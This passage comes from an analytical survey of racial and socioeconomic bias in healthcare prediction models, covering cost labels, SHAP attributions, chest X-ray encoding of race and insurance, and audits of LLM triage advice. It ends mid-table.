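Attributions become more useful once a hospital has a second model that predicts illness on the same scale. SHAP values are additive, so subtracting the illness model's attributions from the cost model's shows how much each input contributes to the difference between the two scores. If the illness model ignores specialist visits, the visits contribute +$900 to the difference for the White patient and −$900 for the Black patient. This identifies specialist visits as the input that makes the cost score diverge from illness. But someone first has to doubt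 the cost label and find a measure of illness, and comparing the original scores with that measure reveals the bias without attributions.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) defines explanations as fair if patients who are alike in every relevant respect get the same distribution of explanations whatever their race. Whether the care-management model passes this test depends on which inputs the auditor treats as relevant. If every input counts, the model passes automatically, because two patients with identical claims get identical attributions. If only illness counts, it fails on the two patients in the table, who have the same conditions but opposite attributions for visits. Popoola and Sheppard also warn that explanations calculated after training cannot certify a model as fair.

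### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models to find out how much the label mattered. They trained all three in the same way, without race as an input, but each to predict a different outcome for the following year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
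|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions almost doubled Black patients' share of the group chosen. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. However, the group chosen for chronic conditions accounted for about a quarter less of the total costs. A hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money might object, although Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mostly prevent medical crises and increase some other kinds of spending.

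Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

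The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label the model was trained to predict, which was cost, with an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Because only the label changed, the drop is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias.

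*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a measure meant to detect a bad label before the final model is trained. AEquity uses a small network that compresses and reconstructs patients' records. It estimates how much data each group needs from how the network's errors shrink as it is trained on more patients' records. The estimates are on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 1 means that one group needs twice as much data as another.

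They applied AEquity to a sample of 1,024 patients from the care-management case, half Black and half White. When high risk was defined by total cost, the measure differed by 0.47 between the races, so one group needed about 1.4 times as much data as the other. When high risk was defined by chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero. AEquity therefore identified chronic conditions as the less biased label, as Obermeyer and colleagues had already found.

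This measure evaluates the label, which attributions do not. But it gives better scores to labels that make high-risk patients of different races look alike, and those patients may differ for legitimate reasons, such as having different diseases. It also works only if the candidate labels include a good alternative, which Gulamali and colleagues had from the earlier study.

Some models predict hospital use instead of total cost. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes one at UC Davis Health in California that identifies patients likely to have an emergency visit or an unplanned hospital stay within 12 months. The developers compared predicted with actual events by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood deprivation. *Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events* (Goetschius, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model for Medicare patients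 is biased by race or sex.

Comparing predicted with actual events is a sound way to check whether a model's errors differ between groups, but it only covers errors in predicting the chosen label. The care-management model would have passed this test, because its cost predictions were about right for both groups. Hospital use may still be a better label than total cost. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients had more emergency visits than White patients (0.35 against 0.19 a year) but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94). A label based on emergencies and hospital stays therefore misses less of Black patients' illness, which probably explains why the avoidable-cost model fell between the other two.

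### Explanations that include social structure

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that explaining some predictions requires facts about society as well as the model. They begin with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give exactly one A in a class of 50, and Mary gets it. The fact that she wrote an original and thoughtful final only partly explains her A, because several students could have done that and only one could get an A. A full explanation has to mention the grading rule and how Mary's work compared with everyone else's.

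Under a similar rule, the care-management programme automatically flags the 3% of patients with the highest scores, so whether a patient is flagged depends on other patients' scores. SHAP values explain why a patient's predicted cost is above or below average, but not why it was too low to qualify.

Smart and Kasirzadeh expect that an explanation of the model alone would highlight cost without exposing the racial bias. They trace the bias to the health system in which the model operates, where Black patients have long had less access to care and their communities have received less investment. Low spending on a Black patient can therefore mean unmet need, and a model that treats spending as need repeats the disadvantage.

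In the invented example, this account offers a possible explanation for the −$900 for specialist visits, which no calculation on the model can provide. Someone who has only the attribution might reduce the weight on specialist visits, while someone who suspects poor access might instead change the label or help patients reach specialists.

A structural explanation for the lower spending needs its own evidence, however. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot be the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues list other possible causes, including transport, competing demands from work and child care, patients' distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. This result supports a role for the doctor-patient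 relationship, but it does not show how much of the $1,801 difference each cause explains.

Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that structural explanations require sociological expertise and don't help in every case. The manufacturer also didn't need to know why Black patients' care cost less to change the label. A structural explanation is most useful earlier, as a reason to suspect that cost doesn't accurately reflect illness and to collect data that can test this.

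### When a postcode improves the predictions

A model can direct help to the wrong people even when its label is accurate and appropriate. Marshall Chin, a physician at the University of Chicago, describes such a case in the university's *How algorithms can create inequality in health care*. The hospital's data analysts wanted to find patients likely to go home early, so that a case manager could remove any remaining obstacles to their discharge. Their first models used clinical data, and adding the patient's ZIP code made the predictions more accurate.

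Patients from poor or mostly African American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model would have sent the extra case managers mainly to White, better-educated and wealthier patients. According to Chin, the analysts were horrified when they realised this, and began working with the hospital's equity committee on formal checks for later models.

Chin does not mention race as an input. The account describes proxy sensitivity, because two clinically similar patients could get different predictions depending on where they lived, and it implies a prediction gap between rich and poor neighbourhoods. The ZIP code reduced errors overall, but Chin does not report the model's accuracy for each group, so the account gives no evidence of an error gap.

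SHAP values would probably have shown that ZIP code mattered, since adding it improved the predictions. They could not have shown which patients would lose out. That depends on how the hospital uses the predictions, so an auditor has to know this too. If the hospital had assigned case managers to patients with long predicted stays, poor neighbourhoods would have received more help, even though the model and its attributions were the same.

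### Bias from missing records

The Chicago model had a visible socioeconomic input. The childhood asthma models from Minnesota had a problem with information missing from the records. These models, which *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* includes among 17 studies of social risk, predicted whether a child with asthma would have an attack within a year. The researchers grouped the children by the HOUSES index, a housing-based measure of socioeconomic status.

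One of the models used five clinical inputs: previous attacks, symptoms, hospital visits for asthma and two kinds of medication. Its balanced error rate was 0.53 for the poorest quarter of children and 0.39 for the rest, a ratio of 1.35. A rate of 0.53 is slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

But the test group included only 15 children from the poorest quarter, and eight of them had an attack. The model predicted three of the eight. If it had predicted one more, the ratio would have dropped from 1.35 to 1.19. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and the study is stronger evidence that such a gap can occur than of how large it is.

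The evidence about incomplete records is a little stronger. In the training data, asthma severity was missing for 41% of the poorest children and 24% of the others. In the test data, it was missing for 53% and 25%. Across both sets, it was missing for 17 of the 37 poorest children and 47 of the 194 others, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

These figures don't prove that missing data caused the errors. Severity was not one of that model's five inputs, so missing severity records could not directly affect its predictions. They are more a sign that the poorer children's records were less complete in general. Families who see a doctor less often will also have fewer recorded attacks and prescriptions, which were inputs.

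Attributions cannot distinguish an event that didn't happen from one that nobody recorded. Suppose a model adds 30 points for a previous attack, and 40% of children have one on record. A child with no recorded attack gets an interventional attribution of 30 × (0 − 0.4), or −12 points, whether the child never had an attack or had one at home and never saw a doctor. In the second case, the attribution correctly explains why the score is low, but the record is wrong.

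Developers can reveal part of this problem by giving the model an input that marks missing information. The dementia models of Liu and colleagues, for example, had markers for years without a visit. If such a marker has a large attribution and is more common among poor patients, an auditor has a good reason to check those patients' records. The five-input asthma model had no such marker.

That model had no input for socioeconomic status, so its direct sensitivity was zero. The study found an error gap, but the estimate is uncertain because it is based on 15 children. The study did not measure proxy sensitivity or the prediction gap. A second model, which included race and HOUSES group as inputs, had an error ratio of 1.25. Leaving those inputs out therefore did not prevent the gap, although the sample is too small to show which model was fairer.

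### Small attributions and unequal accuracy

A model can also work less well for poor people even when socioeconomic information has little effect on its predictions. *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland* (Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues, 2024) used national registers covering 5.4 million people, with more than 8,000 inputs on health care, medication, benefits, pensions and other circumstances over up to 50 years. Its neural network predicted who would die within a year with an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.897 for a model that used only age and sex.

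Vabalas and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the 8,530 inputs that record events over time. Hospital diagnoses and surgical procedures had the largest values, and socioeconomic inputs had less effect. Socioeconomic inputs again came last when the researchers shuffled all inputs except those in one category, repeating this for each category. Among inputs that occurred in at least 0.1% of people, none of the 100 most influential was socioeconomic; 48 were hospital diagnoses, 39 were surgical procedures, nine were medicines and four came from primary care.

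The network was nevertheless less accurate for people with low pensions. Among people over 65, the AUC was 0.824 for those with the smallest pensions (up to €246 a month) and 0.874 for those with the largest (€2,463 or more). This means that, given one person who died and one who survived from the same pension group, the network gave the survivor the higher risk 17.6% of the time in the lowest group and 12.6% in the highest. Most of the difference arose because the network wrongly classed survivors as high-risk more often if they had low pensions.

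The network was also less accurate for people who were unmarried, had immigrated or had a mental health diagnosis. Matching people by age and sex removed the difference only for immigrants. The network's predictions were considerably worse for people who belonged to several of these groups. The accuracy of the simple model with age and sex did not differ significantly for any of these groups, so the extra data improved predictions more for people who were already better off.

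Pension inputs did not cause the gap, because the results were similar when Vabalas and colleagues retrained the network without them. The occlusion score for pensions would therefore have been close to zero. They also ruled out differences between the pension groups in age, sex and the number of deaths available. People with higher pensions had more socioeconomic records but a similar number of medical records. Vabalas and colleagues suggest that low-pension survivors may have more varied histories, which would make them harder to tell apart from people close to death, but they could not confirm this.

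Such a gap can arise even in a model with a single input. Suppose the input is a summary of past illness, and the model gives it the same weight for everyone. Suppose also that among people with high pensions, those who die have average values 1.62 standard deviations above those who survive, while among people with low pensions the difference is only 1.32. If the values are normally distributed, the AUC is 0.874 for the high-pension group and 0.824 for the low-pension group, the same as in Finland. The gap arises without any socioeconomic input because past illness predicts death less accurately among people with low pensions.

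The Shapley values suggest that direct sensitivity to socioeconomic status was small on average, consistent with the result of removing pensions. They could not show the error gap because they are calculated without data on who died. They also exclude the network's 90 inputs that stay fixed over a person's life, most of which concern demographics and health. Vabalas and colleagues did not report proxy sensitivity or a prediction gap by pension.

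A developer who publishes Shapley values also has to measure accuracy by group. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026), for example, provides a SHAP explanation of each patient's risk of returning to hospital and separately evaluates fairness in 16 groups. The fairness evaluation is still affected by any bias in the readmission label, because a patient who becomes ill again but cannot get back to a hospital does not count as a readmission.

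### Does Medicare stand for poverty or for age?

A large attribution can also mislead if the input stands for something other than its label suggests. In *Using Explainable AI to Cross-Validate Socio-economic Disparities Among Covid-19 Patient Mortality*, Shi, Rahman and colleagues (2023) trained a boosted-tree model on visits by COVID-19 patients to five hospitals in central Texas. The model predicted death from ten variables, including age, race, sex, ZIP code, type of insurance and whether the patient stayed in hospital. According to both SHAP and LIME, Medicare contributed substantially to higher predicted risk.

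Insurance type is a common stand-in for socioeconomic status, but Medicare's effect on the predicted risk of death seems to reflect age rather than poverty. Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Shi and colleagues also attribute its effect to age. Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, slightly lowered the predicted risk. If the model were using insurance type as a proxy for poverty, Medicaid should have raised it.

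Age was already an input, so it is not obvious why the model also used Medicare coverage. The trees may have used the two almost interchangeably, as boosted trees often do with correlated inputs, so that the attributions were split between them. Or Medicare may have provided information about health, since people under 65 can qualify through disability or kidney failure and the model had no diagnoses among its inputs. One of the patients whom Shi and colleagues examine in detail was 64, had Medicare and died. For that patient, Medicare may have indicated a serious illness that no other input captured.

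Neither explanation involves poverty, and the attributions don't show which is right. Comparing patients of the same age with and without Medicare would help, particularly those just below 65. Shi and colleagues leave analyzing correlations between the inputs to future work. They suggest that hospitals could use such attributions to direct more resources to patients who are older, come from another facility or have Medicaid, although Medicaid lowered the predicted risk in their model.

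The paper treats the agreement between SHAP and LIME as evidence that the explanations are reliable. For 85% of the average patient's inputs, the two methods agreed on whether the input raised or lowered the predicted risk. But both methods explain the same model, so their agreement shows only that their explanations are similar. They would agree just as often if Medicare coverage were a proxy for poverty.

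The attributions showed that the model was directly sensitive to insurance type and suggested that it made little direct use of race. Shi and colleagues did not measure proxy sensitivity, the prediction gap or the error gap for insurance type or race. ZIP code, which could carry information about both race and income, was one of the two most influential inputs for the patient who died.

The model correctly predicted far too few deaths to show whether it missed them more often among poor patients. The test data contained 3,674 visits, of which 118 ended in death, and the model correctly predicted only 3% of those deaths, or three or four patients. Its accuracy was 97%, the same as if it had predicted that everyone would survive. Its probabilities may still have ranked patients usefully.

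## Race and insurance status in medical images

The attributions for the COVID-19 model identified a named input, Medicare, although it turned out to stand for something other than poverty. The inputs of an X-ray model are pixels, and no pixel represents Medicare or a postcode. An attribution for an image gives a location, such as the left shoulder, and the reader has to guess what mattered there, which could be the bone density, the patient's posture or the machine's settings.

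The arithmetic behind a heatmap explains why. Many networks that classify X-rays end with a set of feature maps, which are coarse grids recording how strongly each learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Let $A_k(u)$ be the strength of pattern $k$ at place $u$, one of $m$ places. The network averages each map over the image and adds up the averages with weights $w_k$:

$$\text{score}=b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac1m\sum_u A_k(u)=b+\frac1m\sum_u H(u),\qquad H(u)=\sum_k w_k A_k(u)$$

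For such a network, the common heatmap method Grad-CAM displays $H(u)$ enlarged to the size of the image, usually without its negative values. DenseNet-121, a popular network for X-rays, has 1,024 patterns, and the heatmap reduces them to one number per place. If a pattern for thin bone adds 3 at the shoulder and a pattern for overexposure adds 1, the map shows 4, just as it would if the amounts were reversed.

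### Race in chest X-rays

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues reported in *Reading Race* (2021) that ordinary neural networks can identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, although radiologists generally cannot. In the final version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), the AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.98 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, and 0.96 to 0.98 when the team tested a network on images from a hospital it had not been trained on. Networks could also identify race from chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

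The researchers then investigated how the network predicted race from the images. In some tests, they tried to predict race from a suspected factor alone. In others, they removed the factor from the images or held it constant, then checked whether the network could still predict race.

| Suspected factor | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predict race from the index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the disease labels alone | at most 0.61 |
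| Disease | Use only X-rays labelled "no finding" | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Cap the brightness of all pixels at 60% | 0.94–0.96 |
| Age | Test five age groups separately | 0.91–0.95 |
| Sex | Test men and women separately | 0.92–0.95 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size | Predict race from all of them together | at most 0.65 |

None of these factors comes close to explaining the networks' accuracy, but some of the tests are weaker than others. Bone is bright on an X-ray, so capping the brightness removes differences in density among the brightest areas, but it leaves the outlines of the bones in place. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check how much bone tissue remained visible. Predicting race from body-mass index tests only that index, and an X-ray shows much more about a patient's build.

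A network trained on Boston data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain part of the drop, but disease could matter more than the other results in the table suggest.

Other researchers have predicted race less accurately or found more ordinary explanations for the predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, got an AUC of 0.66, though with only 1,296 patients, about 9% of them Black. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race prediction from heart ultrasound was less accurate, transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on known confounders. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026)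 cites evidence that technical settings such as the view (the direction from which the X-ray was taken) contribute a great deal to race detection in chest X-rays.

### What heatmaps and masks located

Banerjee and colleagues made Grad-CAM heatmaps for the race networks. Five radiologists examined the heatmaps and found no consistent anatomical location. The team then covered the highlighted region of each chest X-ray with a rectangle and ran the same network again. The AUC fell, but reports of the new value differ. It is above 0.86 in the preprint's text, 0.79 for Black and White patients in its supplementary table, and given only as 0.67 or higher in the final article. All these figures are well above chance, so the highlighted regions did not contain all the information about race.

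The drop is also hard to interpret because the network had never seen an X-ray with a blank rectangle, so some of the lost accuracy could come from the rectangle itself. The team avoided this problem in another experiment by training a new network on the altered images. They divided each X-ray into a grid of nine patches and blanked out one patch in every image before training. The AUC for distinguishing White patients from others was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever patch was missing.

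They also trained networks on a single patch enlarged to full size. Patches from the top row gave AUCs of 0.87 to 0.88, and those from the middle row gave 0.81 to 0.82. In the bottom row, the two outer patches gave 0.75 and the central one gave 0.60. When they shrank whole X-rays to 4 by 4 pixels, the AUC was still between 0.63 and 0.66. No anatomical detail survives at that size, so overall brightness and the rough distribution of light and dark must carry some of the signal.

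### Insurance type in normal X-rays

Images can also contain information about socioeconomic status. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, trained networks to tell whether a patient had private or public insurance (Medicaid or Medicare). They used 36,255 X-rays from the Boston hospital and 6,261 from Stanford. All were frontal images labelled "no finding", without visible medical devices, from patients under 65. Without the age limit, a network could have guessed who had Medicare from signs of age.

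Of the three networks, DenseNet-121 builds up patterns from small neighbouring areas, SwinV2 is a transformer that compares parts of the image within shifting windows, and MedMamba combines local filters with a component that processes the image as a sequence. The table gives their AUCs.

| Training data | DenseNet-121 | SwinV2 | MedMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, all patients | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
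| Stanford, all patients | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Boston, White patients only | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Stanford, White patients only | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Boston, insurance labels assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Chen and colleagues (2026) report the same main figures in the published conference version, about 0.70 and 0.68 for the best network. An AUC of 0.70 is far too low to identify an individual's insurance reliably, but the networks did learn a real signal, since their performance fell to chance with random labels.

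Race does not seem to explain how the network predicts insurance status. In Boston, 44% of the training images of White patients came from people with private insurance, compared with 27% for Black patients, so a network that recognised race could have used it to predict insurance. Training on White patients alone removes that possibility, and the Boston results barely changed. The Stanford results fell, but only about 2,500 training images of White patients were available there, compared with 17,132 in Boston.

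Five conventional models that used age, race and sex without the image reached at most 0.59. This suggests that demographics explain only part of the signal, but the comparison may slightly understate the contribution of age. Chen and colleagues sorted patients into three broad age groups, and a network can probably estimate age more precisely from an X-ray. Training on a single age group, as they did for race, would be a stricter test.

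The signal may also reflect illness more than poverty, because patients who have Medicare before 65 are generally disabled or seriously ill. "No finding" rules out the abnormalities on the datasets' lists, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, but a long illness could still affect a patient's bones, muscles or posture. Comparing only Medicaid and privately insured patients would help separate the effects of illness from those of poverty.

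### A signal that repeats across the image

Chen and colleagues used the same grid of nine patches to locate the signal in the Boston images, with MedMamba as the network. Its AUC on whole images was 0.668. Removing one patch lowered the AUC to between 0.651 and 0.667. Keeping only one patch gave AUCs from 0.592 (bottom right) to 0.638 (top left). The lower third of the image was the least informative, as it was for race.

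The two tests are more useful together than separately. Removing a patch could cost little either because each patch adds a small piece of separate evidence or because the patches repeat each other. If $n$ patches are equally informative and independent, and the scores are normally distributed, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_n)=\sqrt n\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For nine patches with a combined AUC of 0.668, one patch alone would reach only 0.56. All nine did better than that, so they must share some of their information. The repetition is stronger for race. Eight independent patches with a combined AUC of 0.91 would reach about 0.68 each, and eight of the nine single patches reached 0.75 or more.

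This repetition makes heatmaps misleading. A network needs only some of the copies, so a bright region shows which copy it relied on, not everywhere the information appears. Another training run could produce a network that relies on a different region, just as boosted trees can switch between correlated inputs. Blurring or cropping the bright region would leave most of the signal for the next network to learn.

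Occlusion can miss a signal that is repeated across an image. Suppose a network adds 10 points if it detects a certain exposure setting in at least one of the nine patches, and the setting affects the whole image. Covering any one patch does not change the score, because the network can still detect the setting in the other eight. All nine patches get an occlusion attribution of zero, although the setting added 10 points. SHAP values for the patches would add up to the full 10 points if the replacement patches did not contain the setting, but no one could tell from an even spread of about 1.1 points per patch that the cause was exposure.

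Heatmap colours can also mislead, because software often scales each heatmap to its own maximum. The brightest spot can then look equally intense whether the attribution there is large or tiny. A clinician looking at a biased model's heatmap may therefore see nothing unusual, or see a bright patch over the lungs that looks medically sensible.

### Physiology, equipment or age

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for what the networks detected. Stress, nutrition and access to care could gradually affect bone density, soft tissue and blood vessels, or patients with different insurance may have their X-rays taken under different conditions, such as on different machines or with different positioning and exposure. The researchers lean towards the physiological explanation for at least part of the signal, because the results were strongest in the Boston data, which come from a single hospital.

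That argument is not very strong. The Boston training set was almost six times as large as the Stanford one, and Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that this is a major reason for Boston's better results. A single hospital can also have many machines, and its emergency department may take X-rays differently from its wards. The images included both front-to-back and back-to-front views, and hospitals often use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand. If patients with public insurance had that view more often, a network could use it to help predict insurance status without detecting anything about their bodies.

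The location of the signal also does not show whether it comes from physiology or from how the image was taken. Chen and colleagues note that the upper and middle chest contains the heart, large vessels, ribs and spine, which could all carry physiological traces. But exposure and positioning affect the same part of the image. Training and testing on images from one machine and one view would be more informative than any heatmap, because a signal that came only from differences between machines or views would disappear.

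An earlier result shows how easily a heatmap can support a wrong explanation of what a network relies on. Jabbour and colleagues trained a network on the Boston X-rays, with no upper age limit, to distinguish Medicaid patients from everyone else. It also reached an AUC of 0.70. Their example heatmap for this network was brightest around bone edges and joints, as was their example for a network that predicted whether patients were at least 60. They suspected that the insurance network relied partly on signs of age, such as bone density.

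The heatmap alone could not have established this, because thin bones could equally be a sign of poor nutrition, one of the physiological effects of poverty that Chen and colleagues propose. Better evidence came from a check without images, in which age alone predicted Medicaid coverage as well as the network did, with an AUC of 0.70. The two studies reached the same AUC on images from the same hospital, but probably for different reasons, since age, race and sex together predicted coverage with an AUC of only 0.59 among the patients under 65.

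### Encoding and use

Researchers trained all of these networks specifically to predict race or insurance status. A network trained to diagnose disease might never learn this information, or might contain it without its diagnoses depending on it. Containing the information is usually called encoding, and depending on it is usually called use. These correspond to proxy capacity and proxy use in a model with named inputs.

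Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a network trained to detect disease also encodes race. They replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race and kept the other layers frozen. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They concluded that diagnostic networks are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that the second half of that conclusion does not follow. They ran the same test on the Stanford X-rays with several networks. A disease network reached an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients, but so did a network trained only on everyday photographs, which cannot have learned anything about race in X-rays. A network with random weights reached 0.67. The test mostly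 measures whether the features retain some information about race, which almost any features do.

A small example shows how a network can encode race without using it. Suppose its last layer receives two independent, normally distributed features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with the same variance. The disease score is $z_1+z_2$, and patients belong to one racial group if $z_1-z_2$ is positive and to the other if it is negative. A new last layer could identify everyone's race perfectly. But

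$$\operatorname{Cov}(z_1+z_2,\;z_1-z_2)=\operatorname{Var}(z_1)-\operatorname{Var}(z_2)=0$$

so the disease score is independent of race. If the disease score were $z_1$ alone, it would be higher on average in the first group. The new last layer would be just as accurate in both cases, so its AUC cannot distinguish them.

Glocker and colleagues therefore combined three other checks. In the first, they trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. If race helped with diagnosis, the tasks should share features. Diagnosis was about as accurate as before, but the AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than when race was predicted from the frozen features of a network trained only on disease. The disease-only network had therefore retained far less information about race than it could have.

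Glocker and colleagues next looked for the directions in which the networks' features varied most. In the disease network, the main direction separated healthy from diseased patients but showed no obvious pattern by race or sex. In the combined network, sex, disease and race mostly appeared along different directions, like the two sums in the example. However, formal tests found some associations between race and the disease scores, and they warn that weak associations can be hard to see in plots.

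Finally, they measured the error gap on test sets resampled so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. In the original Boston test set, the network wrongly gave the label "no finding" to about 25% of Black patients with some finding, compared with 20% of all such patients. The gap largely disappeared after resampling, so differences between the groups probably caused much of it. A gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The networks detected it less often in Black patients, and at Stanford they were also less accurate for them overall. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but could not explain this gap. If doctors missed the condition more often in one group, resampling cannot correct the recorded diagnoses.

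Networks can learn to use an attribute if it predicts the training labels. Jabbour and colleagues built training sets in which an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly, for example by making all patients with pneumonia one sex and all other patients the other. They then tested the networks on patients for whom the attribute and diagnosis were unrelated. In the Boston data, networks trained with sex matched to pneumonia detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.78 after training on balanced data. Performance also fell when the matched attribute was insurance. Real data are less skewed than this, but the experiment agrees with the earlier finding that a proxy does most harm when the label differs between groups.

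### Whether encoding predicts error gaps

Later studies have examined whether networks that encode more about a patient's attributes also make more unequal errors. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained thousands of networks on the Boston X-rays with different settings. Among the networks that diagnosed reasonably well, those whose features predicted an attribute more accurately tended to have larger error gaps between the groups defined by that attribute. The correlation was 0.82 for age with the label "no finding", 0.71 for race with fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex with collapsed lung.

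These correlations are strong, but they do not show that encoding causes the gaps. A training setting that makes a network retain more information about age could also widen the gap in some other way. Removing the information from a network and measuring the gap again is a more direct test.

In November, Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used a mathematical method to erase age, race and sex from the features of two large pretrained networks, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, so that a linear model could recover little about these attributes. They then trained small diagnostic networks on the resulting features. The table gives the underdiagnosis gap, the difference between groups in how often the system classifies ill patients as healthy. It compares patients under 40 with the largest age group, and Black patients with White patients.

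| Gap, in percentage points | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40, BiomedCLIP | 16.7 | 5.4 |
| Under 40, RAD-DINO | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Black patients, BiomedCLIP | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| Black patients, RAD-DINO | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The reductions for younger patients are good evidence that the systems used information related to age. The evidence for race is much weaker, because the confidence interval for the larger reduction included zero and the other reduction was small. Askari and Golnari erased all three attributes together, so the experiment cannot show which erasure reduced which gap. The erasure was also incomplete, because a more flexible model could still identify sex from the altered RAD-DINO features with an AUC of 0.994.

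Further evidence suggests that diagnostic networks make limited use of race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* cites research that found that networks trained to detect a single disease encoded race about as strongly as one trained on everyday photographs. The underdiagnosis of Black patients also tended to disappear once researchers accounted for age, sex and disease. Both results agree with Glocker and colleagues' findings for "no finding", but not with the gap they found for pleural effusion.

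Researchers have shown that X-rays contain information about patients' insurance status and that errors differ between insurance groups, but they have not shown that the two are linked. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained diagnostic networks on the Boston X-rays and compared how often the networks detected 13 conditions in patients with Medicaid, Medicare and other insurance. Medicaid patients were at a disadvantage for 10 of the 13. The average difference in true positive rate between the best- and worst-served groups was 10 percentage points.

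That gap could arise because the networks use signs of insurance status, or because Medicaid patients are younger, have different illnesses or have less accurate labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that insurance information biases diagnoses, but they consider it a reasonable assumption. One could test it by erasing insurance information from a diagnostic network's features, as Askari and Golnari did for age, race and sex, and checking whether the gap for Medicaid patients shrinks.

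## Language models that advise on patients

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take ordinary text as input, so an auditor can change a single fact about a patient. For example, the auditor can replace "I have private insurance" with "I'm uninsured", which is impossible with an X-ray. In the usual test, the auditor keeps the symptoms fixed, changes one social detail, asks for a recommendation many times and compares the answers. Changing the patient's stated insurance or race measures the model's direct sensitivity to that fact, while changing a ZIP code measures how strongly the model reacts to one proxy input.

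Repetition matters because most models choose their words partly at random and can give the same patient different advice on different runs. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of six models in which 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated decisions differed although the prompt had not changed. An auditor who counts how often answers flip when the patient's race changes has to allow for this. Suppose a model sends patients to the emergency room with probability $p_1$ in one version of the prompt and $p_2$ in the other. Two answers to different versions disagree more often than two answers to the same version, but on average only by

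$$(p_1-p_2)^2$$

A gap of 11 percentage points therefore adds only about 1 point to the rate of disagreement. Comparing the two referral rates directly is much more sensitive if there are enough answers. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, tested all 32 combinations of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance on 19 cases, running each prompt 25 times.

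### The same headache in different ZIP codes

*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) used a single set of symptoms: two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and occasional spots before the eyes. These can be signs of raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent attention whoever the patient is. In June, Wong tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, three models that companies might build into a triage tool. Each had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care, rate the severity from 1 to 10, and give its reasoning.

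In one part of the experiment, the patient mentioned a social detail, such as living in public housing or having private insurance through a job in finance. Wong collected 30 answers from each model for each of five details, and 30 more for a version without any.

| Model | Lowest emergency referral rate | Highest emergency referral rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
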